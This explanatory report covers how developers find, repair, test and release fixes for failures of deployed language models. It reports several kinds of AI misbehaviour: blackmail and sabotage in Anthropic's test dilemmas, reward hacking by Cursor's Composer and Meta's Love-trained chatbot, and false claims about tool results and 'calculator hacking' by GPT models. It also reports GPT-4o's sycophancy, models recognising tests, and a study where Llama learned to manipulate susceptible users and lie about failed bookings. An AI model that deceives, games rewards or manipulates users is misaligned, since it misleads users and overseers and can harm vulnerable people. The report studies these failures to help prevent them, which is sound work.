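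Meta mixes data from Llama 3.1's original training into both supervised fine-tuning and DPO to preserve general skills, but some skills still declined. Version 7 scored 92.3% on a test of school mathematics, close to Llama's 95.1%, but it scored 50.5% on harder mathematics, compared with Llama's 68.0%, and 66.6% on one programming test, compared with 86.0%. The losses might have been greater without the old data, but Nie and colleagues do not report a version trained without it. Weaker programming may be acceptable in a social chatbot, but these losses would make a general assistant worse at many of the tasks its users need.

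### How many cases a repair needs

Experience with NVIDIA's assistant for employees suggests that a few dozen corrections can be enough to retrain a model for a narrow task. The assistant answers questions about topics such as benefits, company policies and cafeteria menus. One language model routes each question to one of seven specialised systems, and another rewrites the question as search queries. In *Adaptive Data Flywheel*, Shukla, Knowles and colleagues (2025) collected 495 thumbs-downs and 729 thumbs-ups over three months, from about 800 users a week.

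They found two kinds of error they could repair. In 26 of the 495 disliked cases, the router had chosen the wrong system. For example, it sent a question about vacation days in Canada to the system for public holidays instead of the one for company policies. In an estimated 16 others, the search queries were wrong. When an employee in the Netherlands asked about payday, the model searched for pay dates in the United States. The remaining 91.5% of disliked cases had other causes, so these repairs could not help most of the dissatisfied users.

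The researchers used a grader to find more routing errors. It flagged 140 decisions, of which only 32 were wrong. They report that the grader detected routing errors 77% of the time, but 77% is also the share of its flags that were false. They added the 32 corrections to 729 other examples, removed duplicates, and used 60% of the remaining 685 examples for training and the rest for testing.

The old router, with 70 billion parameters, was right 96% of the time. A model with 8 billion parameters was right only 14% of the time before fine-tuning but matched the 96% afterward, and it took 0.08 seconds per question instead of 0.26. The new router is therefore smaller and faster, but there is no evidence that it makes fewer mistakes. The test set of 274 questions would have contained about 13 of the 32 corrections. A router could get 11 of those 13 wrong and still score 96% if it got everything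 else right, so the overall score doesn't show whether retraining fixed the corrected cases.

The researchers had even fewer cases for the search queries. They read 250 of the thumbs-downs, found 10 faulty queries and chose four of them. Llama 3.1 405B used these four and the company's internal web pages to generate about 5,000 synthetic examples. A fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model was right 77.5% of the time, compared with 73.8% for the larger model it replaced. But the test used about 500 of the synthetic examples, so it could not show whether the fix worked on employees' own questions. A difference of this size could also be due to chance.

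The table compares the amounts of data in these projects.

| System | Cases from use | Training data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's router | 32 corrected errors | About 410 questions | 96% accuracy, as before, with a smaller model |
| NVIDIA's search queries | 4 corrected queries | About 4,000 synthetic examples | Accuracy from 73.8% to 77.5% |
| Pioneer Agent's request sorter | 453 failures | 1,254 examples | 450 of the 453 fixed |
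| Airbnb's support assistant | More than 5,000 annotated cases | Up to 90% of the cases, before filtering | Helpfulness from 0.658 to 0.713 |
| Preply's grammar model | 100,000 records | About 187,000 examples | 80.9% of labels found, compared with 40.9% using raw data |

Pioneer Agent typically uses 100–200 examples for sorting or labelling tasks and 500–3,000 for writing tasks, where a good answer can take many forms. More examples do not always help. In a programming task, 173 selected examples worked better than 348 that included another model's solutions.

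Collecting even 100 real cases can take a long time. If a failure occurs in 10 of every 100,000 conversations and a grader catches 90% of them, a developer has to search about 1.1 million conversations. A service with 50,000 conversations a day would take about three weeks to produce that many. If the developer relied on user ratings instead, and users rated 1% of the failures, collecting 100 cases would take more than five years.

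Synthetic examples shorten the wait, but they mostly vary the details of failures the developer has already collected. A model could learn from NVIDIA's four queries to respect an employee's country or leave an acronym alone, but the queries could not reveal a mistake that none of them contained. A developer with few real cases is therefore likely to gain more from ten different ones than from thousands of variations on one.

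### When a prompt or a document is enough

Some failures don't require retraining. Before building any examples, Pioneer Agent separates failures that training could fix from those caused by a badly designed prompt or an unclear request. When one model wrote poor summaries of conversations, the agent replaced a general instruction to summarise with a request for one to three short third-person sentences about the main outcome. This helped more than any other change it tried on that task.

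If the model lacks a fact, adding a document may be enough. This is why Airbnb's support workers name missing documents, though the company also uses their answers to train its search models. A document works especially well for information that changes, such as a refund policy, because staff can update it in minutes, while a retrained model may keep repeating the old rule. NVIDIA's assistant misread "RESS", the company's abbreviation for Real Estate & Site Services, as "Resource Planning". A glossary entry might have fixed that without synthetic data, but Shukla and colleagues do not report trying one.

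Giving a model written lessons is less effective when it has to apply them to unfamiliar requests. Wang and colleagues looked up UNO's rules and added them to the prompt instead of training the model on them. On tasks with short requests and long answers, the model scored 71.5 or 72.4 with the rules, depending on the search method, and 74.4 without them. The search often found rules that came from similar requests but did not fit the new one.

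Long instructions also cost money, because the model has to process them with every request. Preply's original system gave GPT-5.4 about 3,800 tokens of grammar rules and examples each time. After fine-tuning, a model with 0.8 billion parameters needed only 375 tokens. On the harder test, it found 80.9% of the correct labels, compared with 58.7% for GPT-5.4 and 72.4% for the newer GPT-5.6 Sol. It also cost about a sixteenth as much to run as GPT-5.4. Fine-tuning made sense for Preply because it had 34 grammar concepts to explain and applied them to every English learner's lessons, while a company with a single rule to add would gain little.

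## Checking the retrained model before and after release

Retraining can leave the old failure in place or introduce a new one. Before releasing a retrained model, a developer checks whether the failure is gone, whether the fix holds in situations unlike the training examples, and whether anything else got worse.

### Repeating the cases that failed

The obvious test is to give the retrained model the requests on which the old model failed. One good answer to each request is weak evidence that the failure is fixed, because a language model picks its words partly at random and can answer the same request well once and badly the next time. If the old model wrote destructive code in 20% of its answers to a request, it would pass a test with one answer 80% of the time. If the test required 20 answers, all free of destructive code, the old model would pass only about 1% of the time.

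Collecting test cases from the old model's failures can also make a candidate look better than it is. Suppose the old model receives 1,000 requests and has a 20% chance of failing on each. The logs will contain about 200 failures. If the developer gives those 200 requests to the unchanged model again, it will fail on only about 40, and the failure rate will seem to have fallen by 80%. To avoid this, the developer has to rerun the old model on the collected cases and compare the candidate's answers with those from the rerun, not the logged ones.

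The candidate may also have memorised the cases in its training data, so the developer needs to test it on others. Meta kept its test prompts separate from all training prompts. Even then, a special test can make a problem look closer to solved than it is. After Meta's repair, wrong-language replies fell to 1.5% on difficult Hindi prompts, yet version 15 still answered about 14% of users' Hindi prompts in another language. The two figures may come from different versions or from different ways of counting mixed-language answers.

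### Testing the repair in unlike situations

A model retrained to ask before deleting spreadsheet rows may still overwrite a draft or empty a database. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied how far such repairs carry over, using failures that Anthropic had found in its own tests rather than in production traffic. The tests put Claude in fictional dilemmas that offered it an unethical way to reach a goal. In one, Claude learned that it was about to be replaced, and it could use emails revealing an employee's affair for blackmail. Others gave it a chance to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

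The researchers fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on several sets of examples and measured how often it misbehaved, averaged over the three kinds of test.

| Training examples | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None of those below | – | 22% |
| Claude behaves well in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, but Claude also explains its ethical reasoning | About 29 million | About 3% |
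| A larger set of the same kind | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Claude advises a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

Training on dilemmas like those in the test lowered the test's failure rate but did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. Another set of examples resembled the test much less, because the user faced the dilemma and Claude only gave advice. Training on these examples lowered the failure rate as much as training on a test-like dataset 28 times the size, and the resulting model also did best in a broader audit.

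The quality of the answers mattered too. In the last step of preparing the advice examples, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. When the researchers skipped this step, misbehaviour rose to 19%. In other experiments, they trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories of AI systems behaving well. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail.

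Training on close copies of a test can also leave the developer less able to detect the problem, because a score near zero may mean only that the model has learned this kind of scenario. Kutasov and colleagues still consider direct training sensible for a narrow fault, such as vulnerability to one particular trick. The destructive macro could reflect a narrow fault involving Excel or a general tendency to take irreversible actions too readily. A developer can find out which by leaving database commands and file deletion out of the training examples and testing the candidate on them.

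Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that, in Anthropic's experience since then, alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

Some repairs also work in settings they were not trained for. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 develop training methods for ten failures, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents had not trained for, in audits with conversations of several turns, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. They did better than methods from 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. One likely reason is that the agents had to improve several benchmarks for the same failure at once, which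 makes it harder to exploit the quirks of any one. Developers can seldom do this for a newly discovered corner case, because it rarely has even one benchmark.

The same examples can also have different effects on different models. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on documents that described different principles, then gave both the same fine-tuning. The models generalised to different values. A developer who reuses a successful repair on the next base model therefore has to test again how far it generalises.

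### Finding what got worse

Testers use a regression set to catch the loss of particular answers and benchmarks to check whether a general skill has declined. The seventh version of Meta's social chatbot, for example, had lost some of Llama's skill in mathematics and programming. It scored 50.5% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and 66.6% on MBPP, a set of short programming tasks. Nie and colleagues report scores of 51.9% and 71.7% for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. Meta's chatbot had 70 billion, so fine-tuning had lowered its scores on these two tests by more than its larger size had raised them.

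The chatbot lost only 3.1 points on HumanEval, another programming benchmark, compared with 19.4 on MBPP, so a developer who used only HumanEval would have missed most of the decline. Overall preferences did not reveal it either, since people who chat with a fictional character rarely ask it to write a program. Before the public launch, annotators compared each new version with its predecessor in live chats. Both models answered every message, and one of the two answers, chosen at random, continued the conversation, so neither model could benefit from a history made up of its own replies. Annotators preferred the newer version 50.2% to 52.5% of the time, while MBPP scores declined over the same period.

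General assistants also get worse in some respects from one release to the next. Williams and colleagues applied the same graders to ChatGPT traffic from four successive reasoning models. The table shows how many of every 100,000 responses contained certain kinds of disallowed content.

| Kind of content | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 11.4 | 38.0 | 17.8 | 39.0 |
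| Harassment | 32.0 | 70.4 | 56.0 | 63.4 |
| Sexual content | 69.4 | 53.0 | 88.7 | 110.2 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 35.2 | 19.7 | 24.9 | 15.9 |
| Self-harm | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 3.7 |

No release improved on its predecessor in every row. The rate for hate more than tripled, then halved, then doubled. The first change is too large to be due to chance, since the rates correspond to roughly 23 and 76 cases in about 200,000 conversations per model. Changes in users' requests and in OpenAI's system prompts may explain part of the rise, but a developer would want to know about it before the release, whatever its cause.

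### Replaying real conversations

Deployment simulation, which OpenAI described in June 2026, tries to forecast these rates. It has five steps:

1. Draw conversations at random from the current model's recent traffic, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Have the candidate write the next response.
3. Search the new responses for kinds of failure that nobody has seen before.
4. Have graders count the known failures, and record the rates as forecasts.
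5. If the candidate is released, run the same graders on its real traffic and compare the results with the forecasts.

In the Excel conversation, the candidate would receive the ambiguous request and write its own macro. A grader would not see the user's complaint, which came after the cut, and would have to recognise the danger from the code. If the user had uploaded the spreadsheet, the conversation would not have been in the sample, because Williams and colleagues had to leave out conversations with attachments for technical reasons.

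Developers more often test a candidate on difficult prompts. For its published safety reports, OpenAI uses prompts from production traffic that caused earlier models to misbehave. These prompts show how a model handles hard cases, but not how often users bring them. They also over-represent failures that earlier models had, whereas a random sample can reveal faults new to the candidate.

Another advantage of real conversations is that they are hard for models to recognise as tests. A model that detects a test may behave better than it would with users. When Williams and colleagues prompted GPT-5.2 to distinguish tests from real use, it labelled 5.4% of real traffic and 5.1% of simulated traffic as tests. For conventional tests of skill and safety, the figure was at least 98.9%. The model often identified these by their exam-style questions or requests for a file called "solution.py".

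### How good the forecasts were

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and tracked 20 kinds of failure. Nine kinds of disallowed content were also tested with difficult prompts. Over three releases, the failure rates for these nine changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them (92%), and the difficult prompts did so in 7 (54%). Three of the six misses from the difficult prompts were for extremism, where the prompts produced no failures from any model and so could not predict a change.

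For the 14 smaller changes, the simulation was right 8 times and the difficult prompts 9 times, about as often as guessing would be. A forecast of a slight improvement is therefore not very useful.

To judge the size of an error, the researchers divided the larger of the forecast and actual rates by the smaller:

error = max(forecast ÷ actual, actual ÷ forecast).

Most forecasts were within a factor of 2 to 5 of the actual rate, and OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the actual rate is 10 per 100,000, a forecast with the median error would be about 7 or 15 per 100,000.

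A forecast is useful only if it beats a simpler guess, such as that each failure will be as common as it was with the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the simulation came closer than this guess for 11 of the 20 kinds of failure, but it was no better overall (p = 0.66). The table shows some of its best and worst results, as failures per 100,000 responses.

| Failure | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
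|---|---|---|---|
| False claims about tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The predictions in the first two rows would have been valuable before the release. The simulation correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would nag users less but make false claims about its tools three times as often. Sheahan found the nagging in the conversation where ChatGPT kept asking whether to continue. However, the overall score gives common failures the most weight, and the simulation's wrong prediction that fabricated facts would halve almost exactly offset its success with tool claims.

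The largest forecasting error was for calculator hacking, a behavior new in GPT-5.1 in which the model passed off browser calculations as web searches. The simulation predicted that this would nearly disappear in GPT-5.4, but it became three times as common. The forecast was too low by a factor of 21, while assuming no change would have been off by a factor of only 3. An audit of simulated traffic could still have caught the behavior before GPT-5.1's release, because noticing a failure takes only a few clear examples, whereas forecasting its rate requires the simulation to trigger it as often as real use does.

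The simulation beat the assumption of no change for 8 of the 11 failures whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, compared with 3 of the other 9. These larger changes matter most, but a developer doesn't know beforehand which rates will change that much, so can't use this result to decide when to trust the simulation.

The evidence is also partly retrospective, because nine of the 13 large changes came from earlier releases that the researchers analysed afterwards. They registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before its release, but then improved the simulation and registered new ones on 20 April, the day before they first looked at the actual rates. After seeing the results, they found and corrected two mistakes that had both favoured their method. With the corrections, the simulation outperformed rates estimated from difficult prompts for six of nine kinds of content, down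 from eight. Williams and colleagues do not treat the remaining advantage as confirmed.

### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because users' conversations change after the release, or because the simulation differs from the real product. To separate the two, the researchers also had GPT-5.4 answer conversations from its own traffic again. Here the model and the conversations were the same as in real use, so any difference in the failure rate had to come from the simulation. The total error is the product of two ratios:

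forecast ÷ actual = (forecast ÷ rate on own traffic) × (rate on own traffic ÷ actual),

where "rate on own traffic" is the simulated rate for GPT-5.4's own conversations. The first ratio measures the change in conversations and the second the faults of the simulation. They can cancel out. If one is 2 and the other 0.5, the forecast will be exactly right by luck.

With a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5, so the simulation itself must account for a factor of at least eight in the error on calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues suspect this happened mainly because they generated responses with different software from the software that served users. They have since corrected this. Using only the most recent weeks of traffic might reduce the smaller error caused by changes in users' conversations.

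Tools are harder to simulate because web pages and files change. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the damage the test is meant to prevent. For 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's employees used Codex, the researchers had another language model imitate the tools' responses. At first, a grader comparing each real session with its imitation mistook the imitation for the real one 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the imitating model the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. This raised the grader's error rate to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing.

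OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a million simulated conversations have only about a 10% chance of including it. So developers still need people who deliberately try to provoke dangerous behaviour.

The method also replaces only one response, so all the assistant's earlier messages come from the old model. In early experiments, simulating more turns did not meaningfully improve the forecasts' average accuracy, but the method could still miss a behavior that builds up over several of the candidate model's own replies.

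Graders may also become less reliable as models change. To detect failures such as concealing uncertainty, graders read the model's written reasoning as well as its answer. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. A fall in the measured failure rate could therefore mean that graders are missing more of the failures.

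### Using public conversations instead

Outside researchers cannot replay ChatGPT's private traffic. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested the public WildChat collection as a substitute. They had recent OpenAI models rewrite the last response in about 100,000 conversations. Although the conversations were two to three years old, GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking at a rate similar to that in real use.

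Forecasts based on WildChat were less accurate than those based on private data. In the main study, the average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent ChatGPT traffic. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would have the lower failure rate 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

It did worst on six kinds of failure related to tools and long tasks, where Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times as large as for the others. A few extreme misses probably explain much of this gap, because the average error across all the misalignment categories, including these six, was only a factor of 3.6. The weakness is still unsurprising, because about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages and 3% were just a single greeting.

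Outsiders usually cannot read a model's reasoning either. Without access to it, the average error for misalignment rose only from 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

A public collection also allows comparisons between companies. Sheahan and Carroll had GPT-5.4 judge the answers of 15 models from four companies to 10,000 WildChat prompts. Eleven of these models also had published results from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in invented conversations, and the two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs in the same order. GPT-5.4 might favour OpenAI's models. Using o3 as the judge gave almost the same ranking, but o3 is also an OpenAI model, so this does not rule out a shared preference.

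### Releasing the model in stages

Forecasts can be badly wrong, so developers often release a new model to a small share of users first and increase the share if the results are good. At Meta, a candidate model goes to 10% of users in an A/B test only after it passes automated checks and a review by people who try to make it misbehave.

The more traffic a service has, the smaller the first stage of a release can be. Suppose a new model doubles the rate of a failure from 10 to 20 per 100,000 conversations, which takes about 235,000 conversations per arm to detect. On a service with 100 million conversations a day, 1% of traffic supplies that many in under six hours, during which the new model causes about 24 extra failures. A full release would cause 10,000 extra failures a day. On a service with 50,000 conversations a day, the same 1% would take more than 15 months, so the developer has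 to start with a larger share or accept that the first stage will reveal only large increases. Even a large service should not rely on six hours of traffic alone, because it comes mainly from regions where people are awake at that time.

Forecasts make the first live results easier to interpret. At the forecast rate of 1.7 per 100,000, a sample of 20,000 GPT-5.4 responses would have had a 0.5% chance of containing three or more cases of calculator hacking, compared with 97% at the actual rate. A developer who graded such a sample on the first day would have had good reason to investigate. The study was not designed to give such an early warning, since its sample began a week after the release and the researchers first examined the results in late April.

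Checking the results repeatedly raises the chance of a false alarm. If a developer tests the accumulated data at five evenly spaced times and stops at the first result that is significant at the 5% level, that chance is about 14%. Testing at about the 1.6% level each time brings it back to 5%. For a dangerous failure, the developer may accept more false alarms, because pausing a release for a day usually does less harm than leaving the failure in place.

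If the fault is real and serious, the quickest remedy is a rollback, which returns users to the previous model. The developer has to keep that model ready to run, along with its system prompt and settings, since instructions written for the new model may not suit the old one. A rollback cannot restore files users have already lost, and it brings back every failure the new model had fixed. If each release contains fewer fixes, a rollback undoes fewer of them, but the developer has more releases to test.

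## When user approval becomes the training target

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it made ChatGPT flatter its users and agree with them too readily, a failure researchers call sycophancy. Among other changes, the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are useful for finding failures because someone checks the conversation before acting on a rating, so a mistaken complaint wastes only a few minutes. In training, nobody checks each rating, so whatever tends to earn approval becomes more common whether or not it helps the user, just as OpenAI's reward for a playful style made mentions of goblins more common.

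Suppose that a response's reward score s is the sum of its true quality q and an independent error e. If both are normally distributed, the share of a high score that reflects quality is on average

σ_q² ÷ (σ_q² + σ_e²),

where σ_q² and σ_e² are the variances of quality and error. If the two variances are equal, only half of the advantage of a high-scoring response is real. Random errors would partly cancel out over many examples, but errors that always favour the same habit, such as flattery, do not. Training can go on increasing that habit after the real improvements have run out.

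### The GPT-4o incident

OpenAI develops many small changes to a model, tests them separately, and then combines them in one update. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the April update combined a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with changes to memory, fresher data, and other changes. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company said that thumbs ratings can favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift, but it did not blame them alone.

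Changes can be harmless separately and harmful together. Suppose that the main reward scores a flattering answer 0.2 points below an honest one, and the thumbs reward scores it 0.5 points above. If the total is the main reward plus w times the thumbs reward, the flattering answer scores higher only when w is above 0.4, so a weight of 0.3 would pass if tested alone. But if another change reduced the main reward's penalty for flattery to 0.1 points, the flattering answer would score higher at any weight above 0.2, including 0.3.

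OpenAI's automated tests before the release generally looked good, and the small number of users in the A/B test seemed to like the updated model. Some expert testers said it "felt" slightly off. The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy but had not asked these testers to look for it, and no test in the release process measured it. OpenAI gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' vague doubts and released the update.

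The A/B test was weaker evidence than it appeared because its measures included thumbs ratings. The model's training now rewarded those ratings, so a good result was likely whether or not the answers had improved.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early use and feedback that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt to reduce the worst effects, and on Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes one case in which a user told ChatGPT that they had stopped their medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT replied, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully."

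OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. The later account also announced new release rules. Faults such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality could now block a release, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the A/B results were good, whereas the safety tests that could block one before had mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI added tests for sycophancy, promised to take hands-on testing more seriously, and planned to let volunteers try some updates early. It also said it would announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations.

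### Sycophancy in live traffic since then

OpenAI trained GPT-5 to be less sycophantic by scoring responses to realistic conversations for sycophancy and using the score as a reward, according to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). On a fixed set of test prompts, the main model's sycophancy score was 0.052, 64% lower than the most recent GPT-4o's score of 0.145. Sycophancy was also less common in a random sample of responses from early A/B tests, by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users.

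OpenAI again reported only relative reductions in live traffic, and the baseline was a GPT-4o model still in use in August, not the version withdrawn in April. Even so, the agreement between the fixed tests and live traffic suggests that the improvement was not limited to the test prompts.

A sycophancy score can become a poor measure once a model trains on it. *GPT-5s Are Alive* accepts that reducing blatant flattery is a large improvement but argues that targeting the behaviour directly will not work in the long run, because models may learn to flatter people in ways they don't notice. If a grader misses subtle flattery, training against its score removes only the flattery it detects. Human reviewers who had no part in defining the score could check for the rest.

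After users complained that GPT-5 was too formal, OpenAI made it warmer, adding small touches such as "Good question". In the announcement, quoted in the forum thread *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, OpenAI said that internal tests had shown no increase in sycophancy. A developer in the thread complained that "Great question!" was now appearing in responses where it hadn't before.

Not every measure has improved. Encouragement of emotional reliance, a failure related to sycophancy, was more common in live traffic with GPT-5.4 than with GPT-5.2. Gubailovsky reports in TechInsider that a Stanford study tracked known weaknesses of language models over the years. Almost half had disappeared, on average 16 months after researchers first described them, but three had become worse, including sycophancy.

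### Training an assistant to earn hearts

Meta's experiment with Love reactions allows a direct comparison between predicting users' approval and training a model to earn it. Han and colleagues trained a reward model to estimate the probability that a user will give a response a heart, using a million responses, 100,000 of which had received one. Hearts were about a hundred times as common in this data as in real traffic, which gave the model enough positive examples to learn from.

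They first used it only to make forecasts. They took ten earlier versions of the assistant, none of them trained to earn Love reactions, and averaged the predicted scores for each version's answers to the same 10,000 prompts. The correlation between these averages and the changes in Love reactions in live A/B tests was 0.95. With only ten versions, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.80 to 0.99, but even the lower end is a strong correlation. A developer could use such forecasts to reject a version that users would like less before testing it on them. Han and colleagues recommend doing so only alongside checks of helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety, because Love reactions mainly reflect a positive tone.

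The researchers then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter model. All three gave the helpfulness reward a weight of 0.7 and the safety reward 0.3, while the weight of the Love reward was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Each version answered at least a million prompts in a live A/B test.

| | No Love reward | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in Love reactions | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
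| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Users give hearts so rarely that even the 28% increase amounts to 280 more per million responses. The 95% confidence intervals run from 0.7% to 18.7% for the smaller increase and from 18.7% to 37.4% for the larger one. The true uncertainty is probably greater, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though one person can give many hearts. Safety scores also fell, by similar amounts in both versions. The paper's results contradict the claim in its introduction that the training maintained helpfulness and safety.

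The responses became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks, but their average length hardly changed. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. The version that gave hearts more weight overused endings such as "Bye! Sending Love!" and repeatedly said goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish.

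This is reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without improving what the score is supposed to measure. Han and colleagues found it only in the version with the higher weight. But even the lower weight nearly tripled the share of responses containing "bye", and in one of their examples, that version responds to a greeting by wishing the user a wonderful day.

People often tap a heart at the end of a good conversation, so a goodbye can predict a heart even though ending a conversation early does not make it good. The forecasts could be accurate despite this bias because none of the ten earlier versions had been trained to exploit it. Han and colleagues suggest that future training should reward predicted hearts only when a response also has a high helpfulness score. In their experiment, each reward model scored answers only to its own set of prompts, so the helpfulness reward did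 not directly penalise needless goodbyes on the Love prompts.

### Version 12 of Meta's social chatbots

Training on hearts produced more hearts, but version 12 of Meta's social chatbots did not improve engagement, which its developers wanted to increase. In the A/B test, engagement breadth rose by just 0.05% and depth fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues also measured each new version's win rate, which is how often reward models preferred its answers to its predecessor's. Successful versions usually had win rates of 50–65% on user traffic. Version 12 had a win rate of 70.7% on user traffic but only 43.7% on internal traffic, which comes from people testing the chatbots for Meta.

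Nie and colleagues conclude that training had pushed the chatbot towards responses that the reward model could not judge reliably. They now treat a large gap between the two win rates as a warning, keep the rates below 65%, and aim for about 60%, though elsewhere in their report they give the limit as 70%. The next three versions stayed within the limit, and engagement rose again.

This explanation is based on only one version. Version 12 was also compared in the A/B test with version 11, which was hard to improve on because it had just raised engagement depth by 18.2%. The later successes do not prove that 65% is the right limit, since the developers did not release another version above it for comparison. The gap between the win rates may be the more useful warning. Version 12 won only 43.7% of comparisons on internal traffic, so it was already behind the old chatbot on one of the two measures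 before the A/B test.

After this failure, Meta kept its predictions of users' reactions out of reinforcement learning. It uses two of them, whether a user will continue the conversation and whether they will give a thumbs-up, only to help select examples for supervised fine-tuning. This limits the damage from a biased prediction, which can pick the wrong response from a small group that a model has already written but cannot push the chatbot in the same direction over thousands of updates. Meta also evaluates new versions with a second type of reward model, which takes two responses together as input and does not supply the scores for reinforcement learning.

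### Learning from live coding sessions

Cursor, a code editor, trains some of its models on users' reactions within hours. One of them, Tab, suggests the next change while a programmer types. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the principle with a simple reward: 0.75 if the user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if the user rejects it, and 0 if Tab shows nothing. If the probability of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

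0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

Training therefore favours a suggestion only when the user is at least 25% likely to accept it. A reward that counted only acceptances would have trained Tab to make suggestions all the time. The actual reward is more complicated, partly because it also depends on the size of the suggestion. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), so programmers benefited mainly from fewer interruptions.

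Cursor later applied the approach to Composer, a model that edits files and runs commands. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues reported in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor could release a new version as often as every five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions, converts users' reactions into rewards, updates the model, and tests it before release. In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the measure of edits that remained in users' code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

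Composer also learned to exploit two loopholes in its reward. One involved tool calls, which the model makes to read files or run commands. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid calls, and Composer began making such calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided a negative reward. For example, if success is rewarded with 1 and failure with −1, a task with a 30% chance of success has an expected reward of −0.4, while a discarded example carries no penalty. Cursor fixed the problem by counting invalid calls as failures.

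The second loophole was that Composer could avoid a penalty for a risky edit by asking a clarifying question instead, because part of the reward depended on the edits it made. Asking is sometimes right, as it would have been before deleting the Excel user's rows, but this reward never made it worthwhile to stop asking and start editing. Cursor noticed that Composer was making fewer edits and changed the reward.

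Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training but also easier to catch, because real users object when their work does not get done, and each attempt then serves as a bug report. The argument is plausible when a programmer's code fails, but less so when a user enjoys flattery or does not recognise bad advice.

Frequent releases also make gradual harm easier to miss. At one version every five hours, Cursor could release about 34 in a week. If each version made a failure 1% more common, the failure would be about 40% more common after 34 versions, but comparing each version with the previous one probably wouldn't reveal the increase. A developer can guard against this by also comparing new versions with one from several weeks earlier.

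### Manipulation of susceptible users

A model can also learn to treat users differently depending on what each will reward. Williams, Carroll and colleagues showed this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They trained Llama 3 8B, a small Meta model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings over several rounds, collecting new ratings after each one.

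In one setting, the chatbot acted as a therapist for users who wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and who rated it positively when it encouraged them. The original model almost always behaved well, but within a few rounds it learned to encourage these users. In another setting, the chatbot's ticket-booking tool failed, and users could not see the failure. Because they disliked hearing about the error, the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk them out of the trip.

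The researchers then changed the therapy setting so that only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from their background descriptions and gave them harmful encouragement, while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. The descriptions suggested that the 2% were gullible or depended heavily on the chatbot, but the effect remained when the researchers left out that information.

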